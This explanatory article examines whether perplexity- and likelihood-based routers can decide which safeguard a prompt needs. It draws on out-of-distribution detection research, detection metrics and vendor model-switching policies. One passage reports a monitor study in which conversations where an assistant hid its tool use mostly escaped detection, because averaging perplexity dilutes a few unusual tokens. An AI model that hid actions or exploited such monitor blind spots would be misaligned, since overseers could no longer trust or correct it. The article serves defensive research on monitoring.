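# Can likelihood-based routing reliably detect which safety behaviour a prompt needs?

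## What a likelihood router measures and what it has to decide

A likelihood router is a rule that decides how an AI system handles a prompt for safety reasons, based on how probable the prompt's text is under one or more language models. A chat service receives homework questions, code, messages from people in distress and attempts to obtain dangerous instructions. These need different handling, so the service has to sort them before it answers. The usual tool is a classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. A likelihood router instead uses a statistic that language models already compute.

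### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. When the model writes, the system picks the next token from those probabilities. When the model processes a prompt, the next token is already there, and the system can look up the probability that the model gave it. The likelihood of the prompt is the product of these probabilities. (For images, where values are continuous, the likelihood is a probability density.)

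Suppose each word in the prompt "How do fireworks work" is one token, and a start marker comes before the first word so that the model has something to predict it from. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability given the text before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| How | 0.05 | −2.996 |
| do | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| fireworks | 0.001 | −6.908 |
| work | 0.5 | −0.693 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a likelihood of 0.00001, or one in 100,000. Such products shrink with every token, and for a prompt of 500 tokens the result can be too small for a computer's ordinary number format. Practitioners therefore add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood here is −11.513. Reversing the sign and dividing by four gives the average negative log-likelihood, 2.878 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, in this case 17.8:

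perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)] )

A perplexity of 17.8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among about 18 equally likely tokens at each step. Higher perplexity means lower likelihood per token. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the same definition and restricts it to models that predict text from left to right. Perplexity is not well defined for models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides.

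Replacing "work" with a stray string of punctuation to which the model gives a probability of 0.00001 raises the perplexity from 17.8 to 266. In a 400-token prompt with the same initial perplexity, that substitution would raise it only to about 18.3.

### Unfamiliar inputs and two ways to grade a detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the data a model was trained on or later fitted to. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the model. A tax question in Swahili is OOD for a model fitted to English customer-service chats but ordinary for one fitted to Kenyan news sites. Large language models are pre-trained on so much of what people write that their builders have to choose a narrower set of reference data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned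 a pre-trained model to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages in safe conversations. They then used the mean per-token perplexity of a new conversation as its OOD score.

Researchers mostly evaluate such scores with two metrics, both of which can be computed for a small example. Suppose three out-of-distribution prompts have perplexities of 30, 80 and 200, and four ordinary prompts have 12, 18, 25 and 60.

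AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Here the positives are the OOD prompts and the score is perplexity. Pairing each OOD prompt with each ordinary prompt gives twelve pairs. The OOD prompt has the higher perplexity in eleven of them; in the other, it has 30 and the ordinary prompt has 60. AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. A tie would count as half, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) specifies. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that positives tend to score lower than negatives.

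FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the inputs it is meant to catch. With only three OOD prompts, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold must be just below 30. The detector then also flags the ordinary prompt at 60, which is one of four, so FPR95 is 25%. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary prompts a day would send 250,000 of them to extra checks, even though the detector's AUROC looked excellent.

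The gap matters because a detector in use runs at one threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, the same detector had the highest AUROC and the fewest false alarms for eight of the nine kinds of anomaly. For the ninth, the detector with fewer false alarms had the lower AUROC.

FPR95 also has a second meaning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, and reports the share of OOD inputs that pass with them. A reader comparing two papers has to check which share each one held fixed and what each one counts as a positive. In *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), FPR95 is the share of safe prompts flagged when the system must catch 95% of harmful ones. Being harmful is different from being unfamiliar, and a score that detects one well can be poor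 at detecting the other.

### The safeguards on offer

A safeguard is a way of handling a prompt for safety reasons, and refusal is the bluntest. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes an alternative for prompts with an unclear purpose. For example, someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display may be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as safety limits allow in such cases, which can mean giving a cautious partial answer.

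People in crisis need a different kind of response. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. By October, OpenAI (2025) reported that this routing was in use, and that it would now send such conversations from users of non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant for a quicker reply. The company said its updates helped ChatGPT point people to real-world crisis resources when appropriate.

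A system can also pass the prompt to a guard model, a separate model trained to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a safety policy. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts such defences by whether they act before, during or after the model generates its answer. A likelihood router acts before. For most prompts, the right choice is to apply no safeguard.

Anthropic runs a system with several of these destinations. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request to its Claude Opus 5.5 model, along with the files, search results and stored memory that the model reads. The next step depends on which classifier is triggered.

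| Flagged request to Claude Opus 5.5 | Handling |
|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity, such as exploit generation | Older model (Opus 4.8) answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | Less capable model (Opus 5) answers |
| Certain tasks in developing frontier language models | Less capable model (Opus 5) answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Outright block |

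Automatic switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps, and the user sees a notice when another model takes over. Everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, stay with Opus 5.5. Anthropic built a similar system for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model. At that model's launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It preferred a fallback to a refusal because the user still gets a good answer.

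None of this uses likelihood, but a likelihood router would have to reproduce it. Some of the distinctions are subtle. A question about a blood test and a question about a virus can both be fluent technical English, though only the virology question may need different handling. Other distinctions depend on information outside the prompt. The virology question is routed from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, but it would have stayed with Opus 5 if the user had started there, because Anthropic considers that model less capable of risky research. Organisations that pass Anthropic's verification can also use some models with fewer restrictions. Destinations can change over time even when the prompts and their probabilities stay the same. At launch, biology requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now gives Opus 5 as their destination.

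### Thresholds and comparisons

A threshold router, one of two ways to turn likelihood into a decision, uses one model and one cut-off. The builder scores a sample of ordinary prompts, picks a perplexity that few of them exceed, and sends every later prompt above that value to extra checking. Feng and colleagues set their cut-off so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations would exceed it. With a cut-off of 100, the fireworks question from the example above would pass with its perplexity of 17.8, but the version ending in stray punctuation would go to extra checking. The earliest perplexity filters for language models work this way. According to Wang and colleagues, they class a prompt as a jailbreak attempt (an attempt to get round a model's safety training) if its perplexity exceeds a threshold.

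This kind of router can only let a prompt through or hold it for inspection. It cannot determine whether the prompt needs a refusal or a crisis response. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that separates admission, which determines whether a request may enter, from routing, which determines the handling policy that applies to it. In these terms, a perplexity threshold is a tool for admission.

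A comparison router uses likelihoods to choose a safeguard. The builder fits a separate language model to each group of prompts, such as prompts that deserve a refusal, messages from people in crisis and everyday requests. An incoming prompt goes to the safeguard whose model gives it the highest likelihood. Suppose a message's average negative log-likelihood is 2.1 under the crisis model, 2.8 under the everyday model and 3.0 under the refusal model. The lowest value corresponds to the highest likelihood, so the message gets the crisis response. With two models, the comparison is a likelihood ratio, the likelihood of the input under one model divided by its likelihood under the other. The full rule for several safeguards also has to account for how common each kind of prompt is.

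### What attracts builders

Likelihood routing is attractive in practice because it adds almost no computation. The model that will answer has to process the prompt anyway, and that forward pass (one run of the text through the network) already yields the token probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. A guard model needs a separate forward pass.

The other attraction of a threshold router is that it needs no harmful training examples. Christopher Bishop proposed the underlying idea in 1994, which is to model the density of the training data and distrust inputs that fall where it is low. Ganguly and colleagues have more recently argued for describing what is safe instead of listing what is harmful, because an attacker has to find only one kind of prompt that a classifier's training set lacks, while the defender has to keep extending the list. A description of ordinary use might also catch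 attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

A router that applies a single threshold adds almost no computation and needs no harmful examples, but it cannot choose among safeguards. Both advantages weaken when the router has to do more. A separately fitted scoring model, like the one Feng and colleagues trained, needs its own forward pass. A comparison router needs one pass per model and examples of every group, including the harmful ones. Ganguly and colleagues call methods that use the ratio between two language models' likelihoods computationally prohibitive, and their own system uses distances between embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) instead.

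### Two assumptions

A threshold router works only if likelihood measures familiarity and familiarity indicates which safeguard a prompt needs. For likelihood to measure familiarity, prompts similar to the reference data must receive high likelihoods and dissimilar prompts low ones. A comparison router relies on relative versions of both assumptions. It infers a prompt's group from which model predicts the prompt best, then infers the right handling from the group.

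These two possible problems are worth testing for separately because their remedies differ. If likelihood is a poor measure of familiarity, a builder can look for a better one, for instance by correcting for length or comparing two models. But if familiarity is a poor guide to which safeguard a prompt needs, measuring it more accurately will not help, and the router needs other information, such as what the prompt means or who is sending it.

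For attacks, Ganguly and colleagues treat the link between familiarity and safety as true by definition, arguing that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to work and are therefore OOD. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, their system had an FPR95 of 2.0%, against 75.2% for the best competing method. But the harmful examples came from OffensEval and the safe ones from the team's own corpus of instructions to chatbots, so a detector could do well by distinguishing social media posts from instructions, without detecting harm. The team also reports 75% fewer over-refusals than traditional methods on a benchmark of harmless prompts, which is harder to attribute to a difference in source.

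Feng and colleagues tested adding perplexity, as an OOD detector, to a guard model. A guard model estimates whether a conversation is safe, whereas an OOD detector estimates whether it resembles the training data. They trained both on a deliberately narrow dataset, then tested them on seven kinds of misconduct that the dataset lacked, with thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the guard model alone caught 38.8% of the bad conversations on average, and adding perplexity raised this to 43.1%. Much of the gain came from jailbreaks, where detection rose from 46.3% to 61.1%. For conversations in which the assistant used tools and hid the fact, detection fell from 2.8% to 0.1%. Only a few tokens in these conversations are unusual, and averaging over the whole text dilutes them.

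The same experiment included harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with perplexity added, the system flagged 10.9%. Translation had made the conversations unfamiliar but no less safe. A likelihood router could also miss a prompt that needs a safety response because its wording is familiar. A language model will easily predict the common phrasing of "I don't think I can do this anymore", yet the person who typed it may urgently need a crisis response.

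## Where raw likelihood ranks unfamiliar inputs as familiar

A threshold router's first assumption is that likelihood measures familiarity. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) relies on the same assumption. It addressed the difficulty of showing that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine industrial use. One important source of errors was input that differed from the training data. Bishop described a way to measure that novelty and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. To decide which inputs have too low a density to trust, a builder can set a threshold so that, for instance, 95% of the training data has a higher density.

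### House numbers that outscore the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this rule on images, where differences between datasets are easy to see. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow learns an invertible transformation that maps each image to a point z, and these points should follow a simple Gaussian distribution. This makes it possible to compute the exact density of any image.

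They trained one Glow model on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and another on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They then scored two kinds of images that neither model had seen, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographed house numbers of SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. This is the image counterpart of the average negative log-likelihood per token.

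| Glow trained on | Its training images | Its test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than their training images. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few extreme images did not cause the result. A model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also ranked SVHN too high. A model trained on ImageNet, a large, varied photograph collection, did so for SVHN and, by a smaller margin, CIFAR-10.

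The reversal also appeared in variational autoencoders (VAEs), which approximate the likelihood through a compressed code, and in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) tested a later version of PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10. When they treated low likelihood as the sign of an outlier, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.16, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

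Raw likelihood works well on some other pairs of datasets. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), the raw likelihood of a VAE trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.998 for SVHN and 1.000 for CIFAR-10, but only 0.630 for KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters, and 0.165 for MNIST. Someone who tested only SVHN and CIFAR-10 would have thought the detector nearly perfect.

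### What a gap of one bit per dimension amounts to

The model's average log-likelihood is 1.075 bits per dimension higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the difference is about 3,302 bits per image. A typical SVHN house number is therefore about 2³³⁰², or roughly 10⁹⁹⁴, times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Yet none of the samples the researchers drew from the model resembled a house number.

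Both facts can hold because the total probability of a kind of image depends on the number of such images and the probability of each. We can estimate this total roughly from published figures if we treat densities as probabilities of whole images. A Glow model trained on SVHN encodes SVHN test images at 2.057 bits per dimension, or 6,319 bits per image, which suggests there are no more than about 2⁶³¹⁹ plausible house-number images. The CIFAR-10 model gives each of them a probability of about 2⁻⁷³³⁹. Their total probability is therefore about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, or one in 10³⁰⁷, so the model would practically never generate a house number even though it can rank them above its own training images.

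### Why the reversal runs in one direction

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but a model trained on SVHN does not favour CIFAR-10 images in the same way. Normal distributions show how this asymmetry can arise. Suppose a model has learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. Values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 tend to fall closer to the peak, so their average log-density under the model is 0.375 higher than that of the training data. If the model has instead learned the narrower distribution, values from the wider one have an average log-density 1.5 lower than that of the training data.

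Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in Glow after ruling out another cause. A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of two terms:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of the transformed point z under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much the transformation f stretches the space around the image x. The first term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term was much higher. The researchers therefore trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, but SVHN still received the higher likelihood.

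For this constant-volume model they worked out an approximate formula. They replaced the log-likelihood with a quadratic curve around a central image x₀ and assumed that both datasets have x₀ as their mean, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The average log-likelihood of an outside dataset q then differs from that of the training data p* by

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{ ∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p*) }

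Here ∇² log p(x₀) is the curvature of the log-likelihood at x₀, Σ_q and Σ_p* are matrices describing how much pixel values vary in each dataset, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the constant-volume model the curvature is negative, so an outside dataset that varies less than the training data gets a higher likelihood.

The measured variances in the three colour channels, summed over all pixel positions, were 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Inserting them gives

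(1/2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian and the α values depend on the model's weights. Squares cannot be negative, so no choice of weights makes CIFAR-10 the more likely dataset. Swapping the two datasets changes the sign, which matches the observed asymmetry. The formula also fits another experiment, in which moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and so reducing their variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

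Nalisnick and colleagues called the approximation crude, and it covers only constant-volume flows. But the gap also appeared in ordinary Glow, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN scored higher throughout.

### The typical set

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) responded by keeping the models and changing the rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, they argued that ordinary inputs need not lie where the density is highest. If a coin lands heads with probability 3/4, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but the actual number of heads will almost certainly be about 750. The sequences with about 750 heads make up the typical set. Similarly, a Gaussian with variance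 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 (√3,072) units from it.

On this view, an input can be suspicious because its likelihood is too high. The typicality test averages the negative log-likelihoods of a batch of inputs and measures how far the result is from the training average, in either direction. The researchers drew many batches of the same size from held-out ordinary data and set the threshold at a distance that 99% of them stayed within. The table gives the share of batches the test flagged as out-of-distribution.

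| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches cannot fix the PixelCNN result in the last row. The letters and the clothing had almost identical likelihood distributions, so their averages coincided. The same happened with a Glow model trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10.

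The need for batches is a serious limitation for a router, which has to handle each prompt as it arrives. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, object that most applications do not supply batches in which every input comes from the same source. Wang, Dai and colleagues applied the two-sided test to single images, flagging any likelihood far from the median for ordinary images. With the PixelCNN-type model trained on CIFAR-10, this corrected the reversal on SVHN, raising the AUROC from 0.16 to 0.69. For celebrity faces, which the one-sided rule had handled well, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.77.

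### Errors too small to notice

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to errors in the models. They argue that nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the true distribution behind CIFAR-10, however many samples they took. The true density for such images should therefore be zero, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong.

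They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. In the coin example, replacing one of the set's 750-head sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. All heads would then be classed as ordinary and the removed sequence as an anomaly.

Even in a model that generates good images, a tiny error is enough to cause a mistake on this scale. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million ordinary items that are all equally probable and 10,000 outside items with a true probability of zero. A model that moves 1% of the total probability to the outside items gives each of them 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 left for each ordinary item. Every outside item then outranks every ordinary one, although the average negative log-likelihood of ordinary items rises only from 13.82 to 13.83. With 100 outside items, a rise of about 0.0001 is enough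 to produce the same ranking. For the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the rough estimate above put the misplaced probability at one in 10³⁰⁷. Checking the model's samples or its test likelihood would not reveal an error that small.

The argument depends on house numbers never occurring in the true distribution, which Zhang and colleagues concede cannot be tested. Wang, Dai and colleagues were less willing to blame the models. They checked a PixelCNN-type model's prediction errors for leftover correlations between pixels. This test had an AUROC of 0.83 for SVHN, compared with 0.16 for the same model's raw likelihood. The model had therefore captured useful information that its likelihood did not reflect. They also found the reversal with a plain multivariate Gaussian, whose AUROC for SVHN was 0.02, which shows that the problem is not limited to deep networks. But a Gaussian is a poor model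 of photographs, so estimation error could still explain it.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit that applies whichever side is right. Any test that examines one input at a time does no better than guessing against some outside source, even if the test uses the true distribution of ordinary data. For example, suppose that 1,000 prompts are equally probable in a service's ordinary traffic. A second source matches that traffic, except that it always sends the same one of those prompts in place of any of the thousand. Both sources produce the same distribution of likelihoods, so a test based only on likelihood does no better than guessing at telling them apart. A builder therefore has to specify which unfamiliar inputs the router should catch before asking whether a score catches them.

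### What flows learn from pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the high likelihoods that flows assign to digits and house numbers to the way flows process images. The flows they studied consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves part of the image unchanged and uses it to predict how to shift and rescale the rest. The likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate.

In a common design, the two parts of the image alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the layer can predict each hidden pixel from its neighbours. A pixel surrounded by black is probably black, whether the picture shows a shoe or a digit. A flow trained only on clothing therefore predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits about as well as those of clothing. Large areas of one colour are the easiest to predict, which helps explain why simple images get such high likelihoods.

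Hiding half the image at a time did not stop the shortcut, because the first layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top. Kirichenko and colleagues then restricted the networks inside the layers to pass on less information. After this change, the model trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits. For the model trained on celebrity faces, the gap narrowed, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

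The flows could separate the datasets when trained to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other. Ordinary training does not require this separation, because it rewards high likelihood on the training images without specifying which other images should score low.

Kirichenko and colleagues got better results by changing the input. They fitted flows to image embeddings from a network already trained to recognise objects. The flows fitted to celebrity faces and to house numbers (SVHN) detected the other datasets with AUROCs close to 1. The flow fitted to CIFAR-10 was less successful, with an AUROC of 0.73 for detecting SVHN.

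Coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation, since PixelCNN and the plain Gaussian have none. But all these models work on pixels, where an image's texture affects the likelihood far more than its subject does. The success with embeddings supports this broader explanation, although it relies on a second network trained on labelled photographs.

### A perfect density in different coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that ranking inputs by density can give wrong results even when the true density is known, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

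Suppose 99% of measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the remaining 1% evenly between 1 and 2. The common values have a density of 0.99 and the rare ones 0.01, so a threshold can flag the rare values by their low density. Recording the same measurements on a scale that compresses the upper interval a thousandfold, to between 1 and 1.001, loses no information, and the rare values still occur 1% of the time. But their density is now 10, so the threshold rule would rank them as the most familiar.

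Le Lan and Dinh proved that an invertible change of coordinates can give data points almost any densities. If the data has a positive density everywhere on a convex space, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, there is a change of coordinates that makes each point's new density equal to its score. It only has to stretch or compress one dimension by the right amount at each point. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates can swap the densities of a chosen ordinary point and a chosen outlier without changing the overall distribution. The typicality test fails in the same way, since it also relies on density.

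Zhang and colleagues reply that changing coordinates cannot raise a density of zero, so impossible inputs always rank lowest. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real outliers have zero density. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 gives every possible image, including pictures of house numbers, a density above zero.

### What carries over to text

The proof concerns continuous inputs, but text is discrete, and renumbering the vocabulary doesn't change the probability of a token sequence. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not apply directly to discrete data, but they point to the related problem of deciding what counts as a distinct input. Tokenization, encoding and the choice of language all affect the probabilities. For example, if a system converts prompts to lower case, "HELP" and "help" become one input with their combined probability.

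Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, because its formula divides the log-probability of the text by the number of tokens. In the earlier example, the question "How do fireworks work" had a probability of one in 100,000 over four tokens, which gives a perplexity of 17.8. If another tokenizer split the question into eight tokens and the model gave the whole question the same probability, the perplexity would be 4.2. A threshold chosen with one tokenizer is therefore not valid for another.

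The other explanations apply to language models to different degrees. Coupling layers have no counterpart in ordinary language models, but PixelCNN shows the reversal even though it also predicts each element from the ones before it. The typical-set argument applies to discrete sequences, as the coin example shows, and Zhang and colleagues' example of a tiny error with large effects is also discrete. They also proved that no test can be free of error when an outside source sometimes produces the same inputs as ordinary users. This overlap is common with prompts. Someone stuck on a crossword may type the same "I don't think I can do this anymore" as a person in crisis.

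### Newer and larger models

Recent work gives little reason to expect better generative models to solve the problem. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) reproduced the reversal with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces, both of which ranked house numbers too high. Detection worked better when they scored each input by how much further training on it would change the model's parameters. With that score, models stopped early in training mostly matched or beat fully trained ones, so the quality of a model's generated images was a poor guide to how well it detected unfamiliar inputs.

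Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why a better density model can be worse at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Whether an input is OOD depends on the likelihood ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a single model of ordinary data supplies only the denominator.

In the simplest example, ordinary data comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and outside data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The exact model of the ordinary data ranks −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, although outside data is much more likely to produce 2. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model with its mean far below zero fits the ordinary data very poorly, but it ranks larger values as less familiar, which is the right order here, and its AUROC approaches 0.92.

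Li and colleagues found the same conflict in trained models. They fitted Gaussian clusters to image features from a network trained on ImageNet, then made the fit worse in steps, and detection improved at each one. Among flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A Diffusion Transformer, a newer type of image generator, also failed at detection when they used its training loss as the score.

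Detectors that use a classifier's features instead of a likelihood did improve with scale, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on examples of both ordinary and unfamiliar images to find out how well any method could separate them using a network's features. Even with features from the largest network, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the simple classifier's AUROC on a difficult pair of datasets was more than 5 percentage points below a perfect score.

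A larger language model would not by itself fix the dilution that Feng and colleagues found with hidden tool use, because the dilution comes from averaging over the whole conversation.

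## How length and complexity distort the score

A prompt can have a low likelihood because similar prompts were rare in the training data, or because text of its kind is hard for any model to predict. A random password is hard to predict even for a perfect model of passwords, while a page filled with the letter "a" is easy for almost any model. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, largely because the house numbers are easier to predict. Differences in predictability also distort the scores of prompts.

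### Entropy plus divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, separate the two causes with a standard identity. Suppose inputs come from a source q and a model p scores them. For any input x,

−log p(x) = −log q(x) + log [q(x) / p(x)]

Averaging both sides over inputs from q gives

E_q[−log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term, H(q), is the entropy of the source. It is the average score of the inputs under a perfect model of their source, so it measures how varied the source is and does not depend on p. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is how much higher the average score is under p than under that perfect model. It is zero when p and q match. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires the divergence, but the score gives only the sum of the two terms.

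Suppose a service's ordinary traffic consists of 2²⁰ (about a million) equally common prompts. One outside source sends four different messages, and another sends 2³⁰ (about a billion). The model fits ordinary traffic almost perfectly and gives each outside source a total probability of one in 8,192, split equally among its messages. Logarithms are in base 2, so the results are in bits.

| Source | Entropy | Divergence | Average negative log-likelihood |
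|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 20 | almost 0 | 20 |
| Four messages | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| A billion messages | 30 | 13 | 43 |

The model would generate a message from either outside source about once in 8,192 attempts. Yet the four messages score 5 bits below ordinary traffic, so a threshold router would treat them as the most familiar. The typicality test flags scores that are too high or too low, so it would catch both sources. But it would miss a source of 128 messages with the same divergence, because 7 bits of entropy plus 13 bits of divergence equals 20 bits, the same score as ordinary traffic.

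The published Glow figures show the same pattern. The model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 2.389 bits per dimension on house numbers, and the one trained on house numbers scored 2.057. If we again treat densities as probabilities, the entropy of house numbers is at most 2.057 bits per dimension, so divergence accounts for at least 0.332 of the CIFAR-10 model's score, or about 1,020 bits per image. The low entropy of house numbers kept the total score low despite this divergence.

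A reversal on average may not hold for individual inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that if the gap between the two sources' scores has mean μ and variance σ², a random outside input outranks a random ordinary one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For example, a mean gap of 5 bits with a standard deviation of 1 bit gives a probability of at least 96%.

The identity is compatible with the model errors that Zhang and colleagues blame. If the true density of house numbers is zero, as they argue, the divergence from a perfect model would be infinite. Real models give finite scores, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. They did not measure how much each term contributes. Their argument suggests a remedy: score the same input with a second model and subtract one score from the other. The entropy appears in both averages, so it cancels.

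### Compressed size as a correction

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, had already found such a correction by experiment. They scored twelve sets of images with models trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, needed 2.21 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10's test images, 0.25 for single-colour images and 8.22 for random noise.

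To vary complexity in steps, they averaged the pixel values of noise images in blocks of 2 × 2, then 4 × 4, and so on up to 32 × 32, which leaves a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew, although none of these images looks like a photograph. Averaging also pulls pixel values towards mid-grey, which Nalisnick and colleagues had found raises the likelihood by itself, so the experiment does not fully separate complexity from low contrast.

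For a more general measure of complexity, Serrà and colleagues losslessly compressed each image and divided the number of bits by the number of pixel values to get L(x). L(x)'s correlation with the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Compressed size alone had an AUROC of 0.077 for detecting SVHN, almost the same as Glow's 0.083, although the compressor had no access to CIFAR-10.

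They therefore subtracted one from the other, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher S means a less familiar input. A compressor that stores an image in L bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(-L), so S is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between the trained model and the compressor, divided by the number of dimensions. Both the trained model and the compressor encode images of house numbers in few bits, so the subtraction removes the advantage these images would otherwise have.

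The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
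| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

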